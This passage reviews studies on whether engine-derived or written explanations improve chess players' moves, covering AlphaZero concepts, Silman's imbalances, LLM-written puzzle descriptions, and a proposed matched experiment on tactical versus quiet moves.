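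Tension in professional games rose after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled above its earlier level, and is now close to the tension in a strong neural engine's games. We would expect this if professionals had learned from engines a style of play that is hard to reduce to rules.

But the increase began around 2008, well before AlphaGo. The study also has no comparison group of professionals who didn't use engines, and those who did could also learn from teachers and written commentary. High tension isn't in itself a sign of skill, since beginners' games have more of it than experts' games. The study shows that professional play became more like the engines' play, but not whether players learned from examples, explanations or both.

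### Learning without a verbal rule

The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, and had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. If they did learn AlphaZero's concepts this way, a player can understand a plan well enough to use it without a verbal rule. Some quiet moves may therefore be hard to describe in general terms but still possible for people to understand.

The study doesn't show that verbal explanations would have failed, because nobody tried to teach the same concepts that way. The comment on 21.Qd2 suggests that a grandmaster can state at least part of an idea after seeing it. Researchers could give the players' written summaries to one group and AlphaZero's lines to another, then test both groups on new positions. If the group with the summaries did just as well, that would show that the concepts can be put into words once someone understands them.

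Examples may also work only for very strong players. A grandmaster looking at the 22-ply variation after 21.Qd2 can recognise the routine moves and concentrate on the surprising ones. A club player might not know which moves matter, and could copy the push to b4 in positions where it only exposes the king. Schut and colleagues expect that other players may need different teaching methods. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejected them, which the grandmasters in the study could not do.

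*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words for concepts that machines have and people lack. A useful word would have to apply in many situations and still convey something precise. "Zugzwang" does both, but "dynamic piece maneuvers" is probably too vague.

In their own experiments, language models learn new words for the length and variety of responses, which are ideas people already have. With AlphaZero's concepts, people would have to learn the idea as well as the word. A new name for the idea behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 would mean little to someone who had not studied the positions, but players who had studied them could use it to discuss where else the idea applies.

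## Whether written explanations improve players' moves

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans learned from examples alone, but most chess books state a principle and then illustrate it with games. Coaches have long argued whether such principles improve anyone's play.

In *How to Reassess Your Chess*, the chess teacher Jeremy Silman builds his method on "imbalances", meaning any significant differences between the two sides' positions. These include space, pawn structure, king safety, a lead in development and whose bishop or knight is better. He wrote the book for players rated 1400 to 2100, and wants them to list the imbalances before they look for a move.

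In *How to Evaluate Chess Positions (Example)*, Silman applies the method to a quiet move by the former world champion Veselin Topalov. White's bishop on b2 does nothing, while Black's bishop on d6 protects a weak pawn on c7 and points at White's king. White should therefore exchange the bishops, and moving the b2 bishop to a3 forces the exchange. Silman says this requires no calculation. Topalov wrote that his play depended on clear positional weaknesses rather than concrete lines.

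The Dutch trainer Willy Hendriks thinks this kind of reasoning is backwards. His book *Move First, Think Later* (2012), quoted at length in *John Watson Book Review #103*, opens with a trainer who asks a student to describe a position. The student suggests a promising rook move, and the trainer tells him to go back to the position's features. Hendriks sides with the student. In his view, a feature matters only if an effective move exploits it, so a weakness on f7 means nothing to a player who sees no way to attack it. Authors who already know the best move can choose the features that seem to lead to it.

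Silman's examples are open to this objection. He lists eight features of Topalov's position, and a reader who didn't know the answer would have to guess which ones mattered most. The exchange even removed the weakness on c7, because Black recaptured with the c7 pawn, and Topalov then focused on the pawn on d5.

Silman's other example is Short's king walk against Timman. Silman notes that the dark squares around Black's king are weak, imagines a white bishop giving mate from h6, and asks which other piece could get there. But the imagined bishop move makes the weak squares important, and Silman has already considered and rejected two real moves by then. This fits Hendriks's claim that players see moves and features together.

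Silman's best reply concerns students rather than grandmasters. In his review, also called *Move First Think Later*, he agrees that strong players rely on patterns absorbed from huge numbers of games. He advises aspiring international masters to look at 100,000 games, but most of his students refuse. He offers imbalances as a "shortcut to pattern recognition". A student who has learned that knights need well-supported advanced squares will start to notice such squares in other games. Hendriks, in *Under the sign of uncertainty*, denies that such shortcuts exist and says improvement depends almost entirely on taking in good chess.

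Watson largely accepts Hendriks's account of how players think, but defends instructional books. He argues that developing players need general principles to guide them, even if the principles are not strictly true. He also thinks a few simple instructions work, such as looking at every check, capture and threat of mate. This instruction is useful because the list is short and unambiguous. Nobody has an equally short list for quiet moves, and Watson doubts that even the best players can correctly weigh several imbalances against each other.

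Both sides argue mainly from experience. Watson says that many players credit Silman's books with their improvement, but these players also studied the examples in them. Isolating the effect of the written explanations would require an experiment that varies them and measures how good players' moves are.

### Turning an engine's plan into instructions

Cui and colleagues did this with puzzles. Stockfish first produces a small tree of moves, with the best move at each of the solver's turns and the three best replies at each of the opponent's. A three-ply puzzle has a tree of seven moves: the first move, three replies and an answer to each. A language model then describes the tree in a short text, which a player uses to solve the puzzle.

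The test covers more than the principal variation:

1. The player makes a move.
2. Stockfish picks up to three of the opponent's best replies.
3. The player answers each reply, and Stockfish scores the resulting positions.
4. Play continues from whichever answer turned out worst for the player.

These steps repeat until the puzzle ends. The Lichess formula then converts the final evaluation into a winning chance between 0 and 1. A player who knows only the main line will therefore lose points if another reply leads them into a mistake.

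Cui and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b, as players on 100 Lichess puzzles. For the results in the table, o3 wrote all the descriptions.

| Help given to the player | o3's score | gpt-oss-120b's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the puzzle's concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description based on the concept names | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Description based on the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
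| The same description after revision | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish plays instead | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The raw tree closed 90% of the gap between o3's unaided score and Stockfish's, and the first description closed 75%. Revision made up the difference. In up to three rounds, o3 compared its description with the tree, criticised it and rewrote it. gpt-oss-120b scored slightly higher with the revised description than with the tree, but by no more than the usual variation between runs.

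Revision helps only if the writer understands the position. When gpt-oss-120b wrote and revised the descriptions, o3's score fell from 0.795 to 0.678. In one puzzle, gpt-oss-120b first wrote, correctly, that Black would get a material advantage, but its revision described the game as essentially lost for Black.

The concept names came from labels on the puzzles, such as "fork". Giving o3 the bare names or a description based on them made no clear difference to its results. A player who knows that a puzzle contains a fork still has to find it. The weaker model gained much more from o3's concept-based descriptions, but Cui and colleagues attribute part of this gain to concrete moves that o3 had added from its own knowledge of chess.

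The successful descriptions also consist largely of moves. A typical one has Black take a rook with the king, then gives Black's answer to each of White's three replies. This shows that prose can convey a small tree of moves, but not that it can convey the reason behind a move.

### Naming the move or giving a reason

In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini choose moves in endgame puzzles and explain them. To separate the reasons from the moves, Parfenova deleted the moves from the explanations. Another model then had to work out which move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen from the position and the edited explanation.

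Nearly all the useful information in the explanations was in the names of the moves. Llama-3.3-70B identified the move 68% of the time with the full explanation but only 7.3% of the time with the moves deleted, hardly better than the 4.7% it achieved from the position alone. A second model's results followed the same pattern.

Irrelevant explanations made a model's move rankings worse. Another model ranked all the legal moves in 50 puzzles and put the correct one among its top three in 42% of them. When it also received a brief explanation from a different puzzle, the figure fell to 26%.

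These results show that a text can improve a reader's moves simply by naming the move to play, and any test of explanations has to rule out this effect. They don't show that reasons are useless to people. GPT-4.1-mini had usually chosen a wrong move, so it was often giving reasons for a mistake, and the models that read its explanations were weak players.

### Thirty students and a tactics book

Cui and colleagues also tested 30 university students, most with Chess.com ratings between beginner level and 2000, on 30 puzzles from *Chess Tactics for Kids*. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's own solution and ten with a description by o3. The researchers rotated the puzzles so that each set of ten appeared in each of the three conditions. The text stayed on the screen while the student played.

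The students chose a move in every position the tree required, so the researchers could score the same moves twice, once against all three replies and once against only the main line.

| Help given to the student | Three replies | Main line only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Solution from the book | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| Description by o3 | 0.513 | 0.604 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

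Against three replies, the book's solutions closed a third of the gap to perfect play and o3's descriptions closed about a quarter, so players still fell far short even with the answer on the screen. All three rating groups improved with either text, though the strongest players gained only 0.028 from o3's descriptions against three replies.

On the main line, o3's descriptions scored 0.031 higher than the book's solutions, but against three replies they scored 0.018 lower. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.12 in each condition, so it isn't certain which text is better on either test. The drop from the first test to the second is more informative because both scores come from the same moves. Scores fell by 0.091 with o3's descriptions and by 0.042 with the book's solutions.

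Perfect play scores 0.722 in both tests because the main line already contains the opponent's best replies. The other replies are objectively no better, but readers had more trouble with them. This was even clearer when o3 was the player. Using its own descriptions, it scored a perfect 0.722 on the main line but only 0.619 when the opponent had three replies to choose from.

Learning a principal variation therefore prepares a player mainly for an opponent who follows it. A teacher who tests students only on that line may conclude that they understand the idea when they have only followed instructions. The test against three replies is closer to a real game, where opponents often choose a weaker move that the book doesn't mention.

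But o3's descriptions did cover other replies, because o3 had the whole tree when it wrote them. In one puzzle, White's queen takes a knight on d5. If Black's queen recaptures, a white knight checks on c7 and wins the queen back. The book explains this in one sentence as a knight fork. o3's description also covers two other replies, but it wrongly calls the knight on d5 a pawn. It also counts White as a queen ahead after White takes a queen that Black has just defended, although Black can recapture.

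Errors like these may explain why the longer text did not help more. It may also be that a student who understands the fork can work out how to answer other replies, while a student following a list has to find the right entry. Cui and colleagues didn't test these two possibilities separately. They also never gave the students the raw tree, so the study can't show how much people lose by reading words instead of moves.

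The main limitation is the choice of positions. The researchers used puzzles because good and bad moves lead to very different results, and the students' puzzles all came from a book on tactics. A correct solution usually wins material or gives mate within a few moves. The study shows that descriptions lose information even when such a solution exists, but it doesn't test quiet moves.

The same method would have trouble with many of them. In the earlier choice between a knight on d5 and a rook on the c-file, the wrong move is only 0.014 worse on this scale, a difference much smaller than the ordinary variation between students. A quiet plan would also need a larger tree.

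### Testing players after the help has gone

A student who reads the solution while working on a puzzle can solve it without learning anything. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) had already used a stricter test, in which players faced new positions without help.

Sixty people who knew the rules but were not experts took part on three consecutive days. Each day they played three games without help, three with help and three more without help. Every game started from a different endgame that White could win in fewer than five moves. Stockfish defended, and the player had ten moves to win. Das and Chernova divided the players into four groups, which received different help in the middle games:

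- No help.
- A hint that highlighted the best move.
- The hint and a reason taken from Stockfish's evaluation.
- The hint, the reason and extra information about captures, checks and forthcoming checkmates.

The reasons came from the hand-written formula that Stockfish used at the time. A program found the terms that contributed most to the recommended move, such as mobility, king danger or a passed pawn, and turned them into sentences. Players also received a warning if they proposed a move from the worst third of those available.

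The groups did not differ significantly in wins on the first day, but the gap grew over the next two. In the games without help, the group with the fullest explanations won more often and chose better moves than the group that had practised alone. It also won more often than the group with highlighted moves, although its moves were not significantly better. The group given only reasons from the formula did not do significantly better than either of these groups.

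The successful group differed from the group that received reasons from the formula alone only in hearing about captures, checks and mates, and it did not do significantly better. The study therefore doesn't establish that tactical explanations teach better than strategic ones, although with about fifteen players in each group, it could easily have missed a real difference. The endgames also suited tactical information, since a remark about mobility is unlikely to help much when White can force mate in three.

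From the second day on, players given the fullest explanations were significantly more likely to feel they had improved than players given only reasons from the formula, even though they played no better by either measure. This is another reason to be cautious about studies in which players only say which explanation they prefer.

Highlighted moves alone brought no significant benefit in one study, whereas the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study improved after seeing only moves. The two studies are too small and too different to compare firmly, but the contrast fits Silman's approach of offering principles to players who have not yet absorbed enough patterns.

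In *The effect of self-explanation and prediction on the development of principled understanding* (de Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt, 2007), one group of chess novices explained moves to themselves, while others only predicted or watched them. Those who explained the moves gave checkmate more often in the test that followed. Part of an explanation's benefit may therefore come from working it out, which someone reading a finished explanation may not have to do.

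Explanations can also make people play worse. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) studied people learning simple games using rules that a program had discovered. The rules did harm when they were too complex to learn and came with no shortcuts for applying them. A correct account of a quiet chess plan could easily have both faults.

### A matched test of tactical and quiet moves

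None of these experiments compares explanations of tactical moves with explanations of quiet moves. A fair comparison would need pairs of moves that are about equally hard for the same players to find and that lower the winning chance about equally when missed. For example, researchers could pair a combination with a quiet move if 30% of players find each one unaided and the second-best move in each position lowers the winning chance by ten percentage points. Otherwise, a difference in the results might only mean that the quiet moves were harder to find or mattered less.

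The researchers would also have to vary line length and the number of replies separately. Testing long forced lines and short quiet solutions, such as the rook move to h2, would help show which difference matters.

Every player would study both kinds of move. They would see the moves and variations with a written explanation for half of the ideas, and spend the same time on the moves and variations alone for the rest. Different players would receive explanations for different ideas, so that an unusually easy position didn't favour one method. Since players would see the moves either way, any extra benefit would have to come from the explanations.

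A few days later, the players would look for moves in new positions without help. Some positions would contain the ideas they had studied. Others would look similar but require a different move, which would identify players who had learned only to expect something surprising. As in Cui and colleagues' test, the players would then have to play on against several replies.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose explanations raise the share of correct moves by 20 percentage points in tactical positions and by 10 in quiet ones. If we treat the answers as independent, we would need about 3,200 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those two gains. For each kind of position, about 800 answers would come from players who saw an explanation and 800 from players who didn't. Fifty players could provide them all by solving 64 positions each. For comparison, the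 four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts gave 103 answers.

Even this would leave out the quiet moves with the smallest benefits, because a matched pair requires a move that clearly hurts the player who misses it. Researchers could still check whether an explanation leads players to choose the knight on d5 over the rook on the c-file. But they would need more than 10,000 games with each move to show that the choice improves players' results by 1.4 percentage points.
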